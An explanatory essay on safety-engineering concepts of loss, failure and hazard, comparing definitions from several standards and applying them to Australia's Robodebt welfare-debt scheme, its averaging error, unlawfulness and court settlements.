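# Hazards and Safety Constraints: From Safety Engineering to Automated Decision Systems

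## Safety engineering, automated decisions and the Robodebt case

Safety engineering tries to keep systems from doing harm. It developed around things that burn, burst, crash or leak, and high-pressure steam boilers were an early example. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes how boilers kept exploding through the first half of the nineteenth century, and how the safety devices engineers added did little good because nobody yet understood what went on inside a boiler. A safety engineer today starts by identifying unacceptable outcomes, then looks for hazards, which are roughly the states of a system that can lead to those outcomes. The engineer then writes safety constraints, such as "Toxic substances never leave the plant", which are conditions the system must meet so that it stays out of hazardous states or does little damage in them.

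The same questions apply to software that decides who gets a loan or a welfare payment, but it is less clear how well the old safety engineering methods work there. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, is a good test because its software hurt a great many people by working as planned.

### Loss, failure, reliability and safety

A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Leveson's definition includes death, injury and wrecked equipment, but also failed missions, lost money and lost information. This breadth is important when the system is a computer in an office.

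Failure, reliability and safety are distinct but easily confused. A component fails when it does not meet its specification. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. Without a specified or assumed requirement, there can be no failure. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, where an accident is an event that causes an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

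A system can be reliable without being safe, like a chemical plant that makes its product without a fault while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. It can also be unreliable in a way that keeps people safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its power supply flickers causes needless delays, but nobody gets hurt because the trains stop. Engineers call this design fail-safe. Improving one property can even worsen the other. A stronger pressure tank, for example, bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage worse.

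### Two traditions

The traditional approach traces accidents to parts that break. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component could fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the accident and breaks it down into the combinations of events that could cause it, joined by AND and OR, then assigns each event a probability. If a leak requires two valves to fail together, and each fails independently once in a thousand uses, the leak happens once in a million uses. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for analysts, list the conditions that make such a calculation valid: the parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and not affect each other through feedback loops. Failures must also be random, a condition that neither software nor people satisfy. The calculation can be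 badly wrong even for hardware. One manufacturer estimated that a lithium-ion aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

System safety, the other tradition, came out of American work on military aircraft and ballistic missiles in the 1950s. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole system that arises from how the parts interact and cannot be found by inspecting each part alone. Leveson built an accident model on this idea, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a system is a set of controllers, which may be people, organisations or programs. Each controller directs a process, gets feedback from it and has to enforce safety constraints on it. Accidents happen when that enforcement is inadequate, and a broken part is only one possible cause. A common example is the loss of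 the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, their sensors produced spurious signals, which is normal for such sensors. The software treated the signals as touchdown, because its engineers had been told that was what they would mean, and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson developed STAMP because she thought the older methods had stopped working, so she is not a neutral judge of them, but she and Thomas grant that the assumptions behind those methods hold well enough for the electromechanical equipment they were made for.

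### Decisions that do harm without moving anything

An automated decision system consists of software and the people and rules around it, which together make or shape decisions about people or actions. The definition includes the people and rules because a score has no effect until a clerk, a policy or another program uses it.

The simplest systems follow fixed, written rules, such as cutting a payment by a set amount when income passes a threshold. Anyone who can see the rule can work out the result by hand. Harm comes from a bad rule, or from a sound rule applied to wrong facts, and the system can repeat the error in far more cases than clerks could process. In a learned model, a training procedure fits the rule to past cases, such as loans that people did or did not repay, and the model then scores each new applicant. Someone can lose a loan or a job interview because of a pattern that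 nobody chose and that the staff cannot describe. Failure is harder to define here, because there is often no specification of what a particular person's score ought to be. Language-model agents are programs built around a model trained on text. They take an instruction in ordinary words, choose their own steps and carry them out through email, a web browser or a database. An agent can send a confidential file to the wrong person or delete records that someone needed.

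All of these losses reach people as a refusal, a letter or money missing from a bank account. The engineering literature describes similar losses. Leveson and Thomas tell of a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing had broken and nobody was injured, but the result was clearly a loss.

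### What Robodebt did

Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare service, assesses income support by the fortnight. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and payments fall as earnings rise above a certain amount. The tax office instead records what each employer paid a person over a year, or over the part of the year the employer specified.

Robodebt used a computer to compare the income an employer reported for a person with the income that person had declared. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019, though its successor, Services Australia, dates the first pilot to early 2015 and lists several later versions under names like Online Compliance Intervention. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later examined the scheme, and its overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*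 (2023), describes the process. If the two figures differed, a letter told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not answer, could not account for the difference, or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income for each one. Where that income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system raised a debt. DHS collected the debts by reducing current benefits, taking tax refunds or using debt collectors.

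DHS had matched its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Previously, when the records didn't match, an officer would open the file, contact the person and, if necessary, get pay records from the employer. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year. Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough to establish a debt unless the person could disprove it. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years. Ministers expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

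The scheme's design made it hard for people to disprove a debt. They had to account for pay from up to five years earlier, though DHS advised people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the phone number of the division handling the cases out of the letters, to push people online. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, which gave reason to expect that most cases would end in averaging. By late January 2017, according to DHS's figures, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online version had debts based on averaged earnings, 99,404 people in all.

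### The averaging error

The rates in this example are invented, and the benefit rule is simpler than the real one. A person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefit. The person reports this truthfully. Benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13: working, no benefit | Fortnights 14–26: on benefit |
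|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | – | A$0 |
| Cut worked out from the average | – | A$400 |

The year's income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, and dividing it by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight. For each fortnight on benefit, the system calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$400. Over 13 fortnights the debt comes to A$5,200, although the person owes nothing. Robodebt also added a 10 per cent penalty to debts, which would bring the total to A$5,720.

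Averaging is certain to be correct only when income was level across the period. If the employer in the example had given the true start and end dates, the system would have assigned the whole A$26,000 to the fortnights worked and found no debt, but employers did not have to be more precise than the tax year. Averaging can also miss a real debt. If someone on benefit earns A$400 every second fortnight and nothing in the others, and declares none of it, they are overpaid A$100 in each fortnight with earnings. Their average income is A$200 a fortnight, exactly at the threshold, so the system finds no debt.

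Uneven income is common among people on benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) thought it should have been obvious to the officials in charge that many recipients work casually, part-time or for only some of the year. In Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission, gave the example of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. He had warned about the flaw in averaging as early as 2017. ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* quotes him as having thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

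The averaging was not a failure in the engineering sense, because the software divided a total by a number of fortnights, as specified. Other parts of the scheme did fail. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it did not match an employer's name. Even if DHS had fixed all these faults, the false A$5,200 would have remained. One could fairly say that the scheme failed against a higher specification, the Social Security Act. But somebody has to check the rules against the Act, and in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, with considerable input from DHS staff, reported that the rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Testing the software against those rules would not have revealed any problem with averaging.

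### What people suffered

Court records give totals for people and dollars, so the number of separate debts is harder to state. Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each on average, and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The royal commission's totals are slightly lower, at A$1.751 billion written off and A$746 million repaid. Some people affected by the scheme did owe money, but the commission complained that they could not get a clear account of how much they owed or why.

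From September 2016 the scheme sent out 20,000 letters a week, and newspapers soon reported many debts that were demonstrably wrong. Many people had moved since they were last on benefit and first heard of a debt from a collector. ACS's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports the commission's finding that some people borrowed, ran up credit cards or emptied their retirement savings to pay. The Federal Court of Australia's summary (2021) of the *Prygodicz* decision describes objections from class members who wrote of hardship, anxiety and shame at being branded "welfare cheats". One came from a mother whose son had killed himself after a demand for a debt that she said he did not owe. BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme, while ACS mentions two. Both report that the commission was confident there had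 been others.

### Why the debts were unlawful

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depends on their actual income in each fortnight, so that people are supported in the weeks when they have little. An averaged figure is what someone would have earned each fortnight if their income had been even, and the Act did not authorise officials to use it in place of actual income.

Under Murphy's order, a debt decision was invalid if four things were true together: the benefit rate depended on fortnightly income; the government assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they reported; it based that assumption on an average of tax data from a longer period; and it had no other evidence for the assumption, such as evidence that earnings were constant, the one condition under which averaging is sure to give the correct fortnightly income. The law therefore forbade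 averaging only when no such evidence supported it.

Officials had been told this before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which handled welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and in February 2015 a briefing told ministers that DSS thought the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was required. Once debts began to arrive, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, set several aside because an average alone could not prove a debt. DHS corrected those cases but kept using averaging. The commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times also describes a draft opinion from August 2018 in which outside solicitors said averaging was impermissible. DSS neither had the opinion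 finalised nor acted on it. It took two court challenges and an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, to end the practice. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged tax data alone.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them directly about automated decisions. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review and business rules open to independent experts. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

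### The settlements

Recipients began a class action on the day of that announcement. The government settled it a year later, and in June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million including legal costs, on top of the refunds and the withdrawn debts. Most of the refunds had already been paid, so the remaining dispute was largely about interest. Murphy saw little evidence then that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

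The royal commission made thousands of new documents public, and two class members used them to seek an appeal and add a claim of misfeasance in public office. This tort requires an official to have known that the conduct was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled again before any court tried the claim. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the new terms on 23 June 2026 and remarked that the case for misfeasance was stronger for the period from 2017 on, when the scheme continued although its problems were widely known.

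The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation plus legal costs and the cost of running the payout. The company that funded the litigation will receive A$35 million of the compensation. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750. Others with an averaged debt can take A$1,000 if they show that it caused them loss. Anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead, with compensation for psychiatric illness capped at A$50,000. The settlement also covers people who became psychiatrically ill as a result of the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

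AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people stand to receive money. As of late October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* listed the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so much of the cost is probably money that the government never had a right to.

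## What a hazard is, and how it differs from causes, failures and risks

Several things in Robodebt could be called its hazard: the averaging formula, the yearly totals from the tax office, the letters without a phone number, or the false debts. Safety engineers would disagree about which of these is the hazard, because they use at least five definitions of the term. The US Department of the Air Force, whose safety glossary lists terms by agency, notes that each agency tends to define the same term differently. The choice of definition matters because engineers write safety constraints against the hazards they list. If Australian officials had listed "averaging" as the hazard, they could have crossed it off after replacing averaging with another bad estimate of fortnightly income.

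### Hazards as sources of harm

The shortest definition of a hazard, a "potential source of harm", comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, uses the same wording and notes that a hazard can be named after its origin or the expected harm, as in "toxic hazard" or "crushing hazard". ISO 45001, the standard for safety at work, has almost the same definition. A note to that definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in ERA's *Hazard*, also includes hazardous situations and circumstances that could expose people to injury, so a hazard need not be a physical object.

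ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous situation as the exposure of people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. For example, electric current inside a patient monitor is a hazard. If the casing becomes live while a patient's hand is resting on it, the patient is in a hazardous situation, and the shock is the harm.

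Information does not fit this scheme well, although ISO 14971 lists incorrect manuals and displays among its examples of hazards. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, points out that a display cannot harm anyone directly. In its example, a software bug causes a program to show the wrong medicine, and the patient takes it and goes into allergic shock. The bug, the display and the medicine all meet the definition of a hazard because each is a potential source of harm.

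Companies avoid this problem by narrowing the definition. Some define the hazard as the last link before exposure, which here is the wrong medicine. Others define it as the device's outward behaviour, which here is the wrong display. Under the second definition, the patient is exposed to the medicine but never to the hazard, so "hazardous situation" no longer has its official meaning. The two definitions identify the same hazard when the source is a toxic material or a live casing, and the Johner Institute finds that they differ only for information. Nearly everything a decision system produces is information, so lenders and welfare agencies routinely face an ambiguity that device makers face only in some cases.

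### Hazards as conditions and malfunctions

*System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event". That event, or series of events, is called a mishap, and it results in death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The standard has separate terms for things that people often confuse with hazards. A toxic chemical is a hazardous material, and the mechanism that triggers a hazard, such as a corroded valve, is a causal factor.

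This definition is very wide in that it covers even a potential condition, such as a tank that might corrode one day, if it could lead to a mishap. But it is narrow in that the event must be unplanned and the harm unintentional. The only planned events the department expressly counts are those that damage the environment. DHS planned to send its letters and the software sent them as planned, so an analyst who wanted to list Robodebt's hazards under this standard would have to argue that the unplanned event was the hardship that followed.

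ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the system under analysis. This definition works as long as the system does no harm when it functions as intended, but that isn't true of some driver aids. An emergency braking system can misidentify a road sign as a car and brake hard on a motorway even though no part has failed.

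The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), covered such cases in a companion standard, ISO 21448. Its definition of a hazard has "hazardous" in place of "malfunctioning", and the behaviour in question is that of the whole vehicle. Harm then comes about in steps:

1. The vehicle has a functional insufficiency. This can be a gap in the specification, such as an incomplete rule for the distance to the car ahead, or a limit in performance, such as a camera that confuses some signs with cars.
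2. A triggering condition, for example one particular sign on one stretch of road, activates the insufficiency.
3. The vehicle behaves hazardously and brakes for no reason.
4. Harm follows if the surroundings make the braking dangerous, say because a lorry is close behind, and if nobody gains control in time.

ISO treats the lorry and the lack of control as contributing factors and reserves the word "source" for the hazard. An insufficiency can also cause the lack of control. In one of ISO's examples, a motorway assistant steers along a wrong path while the driver is not paying attention, and the camera meant to detect inattention fails to do so. ISO also covers the shortcomings of machine-learning algorithms in this standard, which makes sense because a model that misreads a picture has usually not broken down.

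Robodebt fits this framework closely. The specification was insufficient because it treated a share of a person's yearly income as their income for a fortnight. Uneven earnings were the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour was a demand for money that the person did not owe. People could have regained control with old payslips or a phone call to the right office, but Robodebt made both hard to obtain. Under ISO 26262's definition alone, an analyst would have listed only the online system's actual faults, such as deleting earnings or counting them twice.

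The wider definition is circular, however, because it defines a hazard as a source of harm that comes from hazardous behaviour. Somebody still has to decide which behaviour is hazardous, and ISO leaves this to acceptance criteria. For a lane-keeping assistant, it suggests comparing an unwanted tug on the steering with a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle. A welfare debt has no comparable physical benchmark. The nearest equivalent is the law, which in Australia made the benefit depend on actual income in each fortnight.

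### Hazards as states of the system

For Leveson, a hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when it coincides with the worst conditions the environment can present. To write this out formally, let S be the set of states the system can be in and E the set of conditions its environment can be in. The hazardous states H are then

H = { s ∈ S : there is some e ∈ E such that s and e together lead to a loss }

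A chemical plant that has released toxic gas is in H even if the wind blows the gas out to sea, because a different wind would have blown it into town. The wind belongs to e, and so does a mountain, although people in aviation often call a mountain in the flight path a hazard. Ladkin, who examined the definitions of hazard and risk in 1998, notes that drivers would also call a pothole or a child running after a football a hazard. For Leveson, the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain, because a designer can do something about the aircraft.

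On its own the formula is too wide. Let s be "aircraft in flight" and let e be a thunderstorm violent enough to break up the airframe. Together they lead to a loss, so every flight is a hazard and the only way to prevent it is to stop flying. Leveson makes the same objection to definitions based on the "potential to do harm", under which almost every state of a system qualifies. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that works from losses back to hazards and their causes, repairs the definition with three criteria:

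- A hazard is a state or condition of the whole system, so a fault in a component or a state of the environment does not count.
- In some worst-case environment, it will lead to a loss.
- It is a state to prevent, which the system never has to be in to do its job.

The requirement that a hazard be a state to prevent excludes "aircraft in flight". If N is the set of states that the system must normally be in to achieve its purpose, the hazards are the members of H that are not in N. Flying is in N, so it is not a hazard, but flying closer to another aircraft than the minimum separation is a hazard because it is not in N. Applying the formula still takes some common sense. It counts a torn seat cover as a hazard, because an aircraft with one is lost if a meteorite hits it, and the torn cover is not in N. A strict definition would also require that e would not have led to the loss without s.

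Ladkin found a deeper problem in the claim that a hazard *will* lead to a loss. He tested Leveson's 1995 definition, in which the accident follows "inevitably", on a model small enough to work out by hand. Two counters make up the system and a third is its environment. Each counter shows 1, 2 or 3 and can only count upwards. At each step, one of the counters still below 3, chosen with equal probability, goes up by one. The system starts at 1, 1, and the environment is equally likely to start at 1, 2 or 3. The loss is the combination 1, 2, 3.

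The system state 1, 2 is a hazard, because the loss follows if the environment moves to 3. The starting state 1, 1 is not a hazard. Even if the environment is already at 3, the next combination is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3, and the loss can no longer happen from 2, 1, 3. Yet the system goes straight from its starting state to the loss in 13/54 of all runs, about 24 per cent, and reaches the loss through the hazard in only 5/81, about 6 per cent. Roughly four in five losses therefore never pass through a hazard, so an estimate based on the hazard alone would badly understate the risk.

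Ladkin argues that changing "inevitably" to "with unacceptable probability" does not help. If the threshold is low, every state from which an accident is possible becomes a hazard, but if it is high, there are still losses that occur without the system first entering a hazardous state.

Leveson's later wording drops "inevitably" but keeps "will lead to", so the objection still applies. It matters little in aviation, because aircraft move continuously and cannot collide without first coming too close. But software can stop a correct benefit payment in a single step, with no intermediate state that an alarm could detect. Anyone listing the hazards of such a system should therefore check, for each loss, that it cannot happen without one of the listed hazards.

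### Common mistakes

Leveson and Thomas recommend writing each hazard as a system and an unsafe condition, as in "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight", with a link to the losses it can lead to. This format makes it easier to spot common mistakes, such as listing "brake failure" or "operator is distracted" as hazards when they are causes. Causes come into the analysis later, and an analyst who starts from them is likely to overlook less obvious ways of reaching the same dangerous state.

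The hazard "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular because the list of hazards is meant to define "unsafe". Leveson and Thomas object to "unintended" and "accidental" for the same reason. They also suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, since a longer list probably contains unnecessary detail.

Engineers trained in older methods tend to define hazards as departures from the specified function. A list made this way can omit the case where a crew flies a fully working aircraft into a hillside. It would also have omitted Robodebt's income averaging, because the system was specified to work that way.

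The criteria are hard to apply, and some of Leveson's own examples break them. For a robot that was to service the Space Shuttle's heat tiles, damage to the robot is both a loss and a hazard. For a new management structure at NASA, the hazard is "Poor engineering and management decision making leading to a loss", which uses "poor" in place of "unsafe". One of the hazards in the later handbook is a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission, and the corresponding loss is "loss of mission". When the loss is a failed mission or missing information, the hazard and the loss may be nearly the same. Analysts of decision systems will probably run into this often.

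### Four hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same four examples, outside its own industry where necessary.

| Definition of hazard | Sealed tank of toxic chemical | Failed brakes | Two aircraft too close | Wrong medicine on a display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential source of harm (Guide 51) | Hazard | Hazard | Unclear: the moving aircraft are the source | Hazard, but so are the bug and the medicine |
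| Source, separate from exposure (ISO 14971) | Hazard; a leak that reaches people is a hazardous situation | Hazard or cause, depending on the company's reading | Hazardous situation | Hazard or cause, depending on the company's reading |
| Condition that could lead to a mishap (MIL-STD-882E) | The chemical is a hazardous material; keeping it where it could leak is a hazard | Hazard or causal factor | Hazard | Hazard; the bug is a causal factor |
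| Source of harm from malfunction (ISO 26262) | Not a hazard | The hazard is a car that does not slow down | Hazard only if a malfunction brought them together | Hazard only if the program departs from its specification |
| Source of harm from hazardous behaviour (ISO 21448) | Outside the standard's scope | Left to ISO 26262 | Hazard if the system brought them together while working as built | Hazard if the program works as built but its specification or performance is inadequate |
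| System state to prevent (STPA) | Not a hazard; a release is | Cause | Hazard | Hazard |

Definitions of a hazard differ on whether brake failure counts as one, because failures and hazards overlap but are not the same. Brakes can fail without creating a hazard, for example when the car is in a locked garage. A hazard can also arise without a failure, as when a car with working brakes is going too fast for an icy road. Leveson quotes C. O. Miller, one of the founders of system safety, as saying that distinguishing hazards from failures is part of understanding how safety differs from reliability.

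For the medical display, an STPA analyst could state the hazard as "The system shows a medicine other than the one prescribed for the patient". In the worst-case environment, the nurse trusts the screen. If the analyst can also influence how nurses check prescriptions, the analyst can define the hazard one step closer to the harm, as "A patient receives a medicine that was not prescribed for them".

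None of these judgments depends on how likely the harm is, which is a matter of risk. *Name it to tame it*, an article by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant, which is a greater risk in a densely populated area even though the plant is the same. Moving the plant to a desert would reduce the risk without changing the hazard.

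"Risk" has a second meaning that causes trouble in work on AI. In *Medical devices* (2026), a final draft of guidance on machine learning, CEN notes that two general AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. CEN considers this definition useful for running an organisation, but for medical devices it defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The two definitions identify different risks in Robodebt. The government wanted savings, so a low rate of debt recovery was a risk in the organisational sense, but a recipient's hardship was one only if avoiding it was also an objective.

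### Candidates from decision systems

Lists of AI hazards often contain entries like those below. Only the last meets the STPA criteria as written, and it can still be improved.

| Candidate | What it is | Rewritten as a state to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The model is biased | Cause, or circular if "biased" only means "unfair" | The lender has refused people from one group whom it would have accepted from another |
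| The training data are unrepresentative | Cause | The clinic has told a patient with a tumour that no follow-up is needed |
| The chatbot states something false | Event, and sometimes normal operation | The agency has given a claimant a wrong appeal deadline and has not corrected it |
| Applicants are scored | Normal operation | The lender is using a score based on another person's records |
| The agency collects a debt its evidence does not support | Hazard | The agency asserts or collects a debt its evidence does not support |

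**Bias and training data.** A biased model can lead a lender to refuse the wrong people, but only if the lender uses it. A lender can also refuse the wrong people without a biased model, for example through a postcode rule that a manager wrote by hand. If the lender lists "biased model" as the hazard, it can replace the model, keep the postcode rule and appear to have dealt with the hazard. Unrepresentative training data are further back in the chain of causes, since they may or may not produce a model that does worse for the people they leave out. The clinic's hazard could equally come from a blurred photograph or a typing error, so the clinic has to guard against those as well.

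Both bias and bad data would qualify as hazards if a hazard is defined as a source of harm. CEN includes unwanted bias and data management among the topics that the risks of machine learning can relate to. It is sensible for a manufacturer to list these causes so that the people who can fix the data know they need to, but listing only causes creates problems.

Making a false statement is not a hazard for every chatbot, since one that writes stories does so as part of its job. It is closer to a hazard for a welfare agency's chatbot, but it is an event, and a hazard is better described as a state. If the chatbot gives a claimant the wrong deadline, the claimant is in danger until someone corrects the mistake or the deadline passes. Describing the hazard as a state makes it clear that the agency can prevent the loss either by not giving the wrong date or by finding the claimant and correcting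 the mistake.

For a lender, "applicants are scored" is a state like "aircraft in flight": it can lead to losses, but the system was set up to produce it. People disagree about what scoring systems are for, whereas hardly anyone disputes the purpose of aircraft. Someone who believes that no employer should rank job applicants by their facial expressions will call every such score a hazard, while an employer who bought the software will count scoring among the normal states. The requirement that a hazard be a state to prevent cannot settle this disagreement, because the result depends on who decides the system's purpose. A legislature can settle it by banning a particular use, which takes the state out of N and makes it a hazard by law.

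**Collecting unsupported debts** meets all three criteria. It describes the agency as a whole, including its software, rules and staff. It leads to a loss in a bad enough environment, where the person owes nothing, has lost the payslips and has no savings. And a welfare agency never needs to do it to do its job. Some of the people Robodebt pursued did owe money. The agency was in the same hazardous state when it pursued them, even though it took no money they didn't owe, much as a gas release harms nobody when the wind blows the gas away from people.

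"Collects" is too narrow, however. The government never recovered roughly A$1 billion of the debts it unlawfully asserted. A hazard defined by collection would leave out those demands, although people who never paid still had to live with them. The wording about evidence is also better than "a debt the person does not owe", because an agency often cannot tell whether a person owes the money but can always check what evidence it has.

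### Hazards as events: the OECD definitions

The most prominent definition written specially for AI starts instead from the need to report harm across countries. It comes from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and on what the OECD describes as over 18 months of deliberation among experts and policymakers. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard has the same definition, except that instead of leading to harm, the system's development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

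Perset and Aranda's AI hazards include near misses, AI-related risks that could lead to incidents, and elements of a system's design, training and operating context. An unrepresentative data set, which is a cause in STPA, can therefore be an AI hazard. The definition also does not exclude normal operation. Scoring loan applicants could plausibly lead to a violation of somebody's rights, so a strict reader might report every bank that starts doing it. Perset and Aranda let each country decide which incidents and hazards to cover, and in practice countries have to use that decision to keep the category from including everything.

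The OECD's terms are easy to confuse with the engineers'. Leveson calls a dangerous event an incident if it causes no loss and an accident if it does. Perset and Aranda call the event a hazard if it causes no harm and an incident if it does. A company's report of "twelve incidents and no harm" would therefore make sense in Leveson's terms but would be contradictory in the OECD's.

Leveson does not think it matters whether analysts define a hazard as an event or a condition, provided they are consistent. For example, a release of chemicals is an event, and chemicals in the air are a condition that persists until another event changes it. But she points out that if hazards are defined as events, they are no different from incidents.

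For a decision system, the choice between defining a hazard as an event and defining it as a state can matter more. If a false debt is an event, it happens on the day the agency raises it. Officials can count such events, compare one month with another and send the numbers to a regulator. Defined as a state, the false debt lasts until somebody withdraws it, and until then the person can lose a tax refund or get a call from a debt collector. An agency that monitors only events could stop raising false debts and report that the hazard had disappeared while still collecting the old ones. The OECD wording allows a hazard to be a state, because a "circumstance" can persist, but whoever fills in the report still has to think of it that way.

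### Which definition suits which job

Defining hazards as sources works well for energy and materials. An inspector can walk through a factory and list every gas cylinder, press and high-voltage cabinet before anyone has agreed on what the wider system is. Chlorine is toxic everywhere, so a cylinder can keep its warning label when it moves to another site. The definition is loose, but this matters little here because the competing readings from the medical-device industry lead to the same answer for a toxic material or a live casing.

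Whether information is a source of harm depends on how it is used. Before Robodebt, officials used the tax office's yearly income totals only to choose which files to check, but under Robodebt the same totals were used as evidence of debt. An inventory that listed "annual income data" as a source of harm would not have shown this change.

Defining hazards as malfunctions has a narrower use, for equipment whose specification people have good reason to trust. The remaining danger then comes mostly from parts that do not meet the specification. Event-based definitions are for reporting, because a regulator who wants to compare thousands of cases from different countries needs dated events and cannot wait for every developer to model the states of its system.

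Defining hazards as states works better for design, especially for software, because designers can rule out a state without knowing every way the system could enter it. The description also holds whether the cause is a bug, a bad rule or a hurried clerk. But the method relies heavily on judgement. Leveson accepts that no tool exists for identifying hazards and that there is no right or wrong set, only one that stakeholders agree on. Ladkin reports that another safety researcher, John McDermid, considered a precise definition impossible. Ladkin replied that engineers would then need reliable guidelines for using the word, and that someone could write those guidelines down and call them the definition. The STPA criteria come close to being such guidelines, though someone must still decide what the system is for and which losses count.

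An agency could also use the definitions together. It could keep an inventory of its data sources and models, record incidents as events, and link both to a short list of states to prevent. In Robodebt's case, the state to prevent would be an unsupported debt that the agency asserts or collects. The agency would list the averaging formula and the use of yearly totals as causes, and the missing phone number as one reason people found it so hard to get the debt withdrawn.

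## What counts as harm when nobody is physically injured

An unsupported debt is a hazard only because it can lead to a loss, so an analyst has to decide which losses count before listing any hazards. People rarely argue about this for aircraft, but it matters a great deal for Robodebt. An analyst who counted only bodily injury would include the suicides and leave out the money people lost, the worry, and the shame of being called a cheat.

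### Three editions of Guide 51

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the source of the definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm", has had three editions, each with a different definition of harm. The first, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), defines harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. The second, *Safety aspects* (1999), adds damage to the environment. The third, *Safety aspects* (2014), drops the word "physical" and defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. ISO and IEC reviewed and confirmed this edition in July 2025.

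There is little evidence that "physical" was removed in order to include psychological harm. The foreword lists the main changes, even the replacement of "harmful event" by "hazardous event", but not this one. The French text of the same edition still has *blessure physique*, "physical injury". Its foreword explains that the change to "hazardous event" affects only the English version, so somebody compared the two versions but left this difference unexplained. In the same year, ISO/IEC (2014) issued a companion guide on child safety whose scope excludes non-physical harm, such as the psychological harm of intimidation. That exclusion can support either reading, because it keeps psychological harm out of that guide but would be unnecessary if "harm" could never include it.

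Electropedia's entry for *harm* (2013) still uses the 1999 definition. A second Electropedia entry, taken from another IEC guide, covers physical injury or damage to "persons, property, and livestock".

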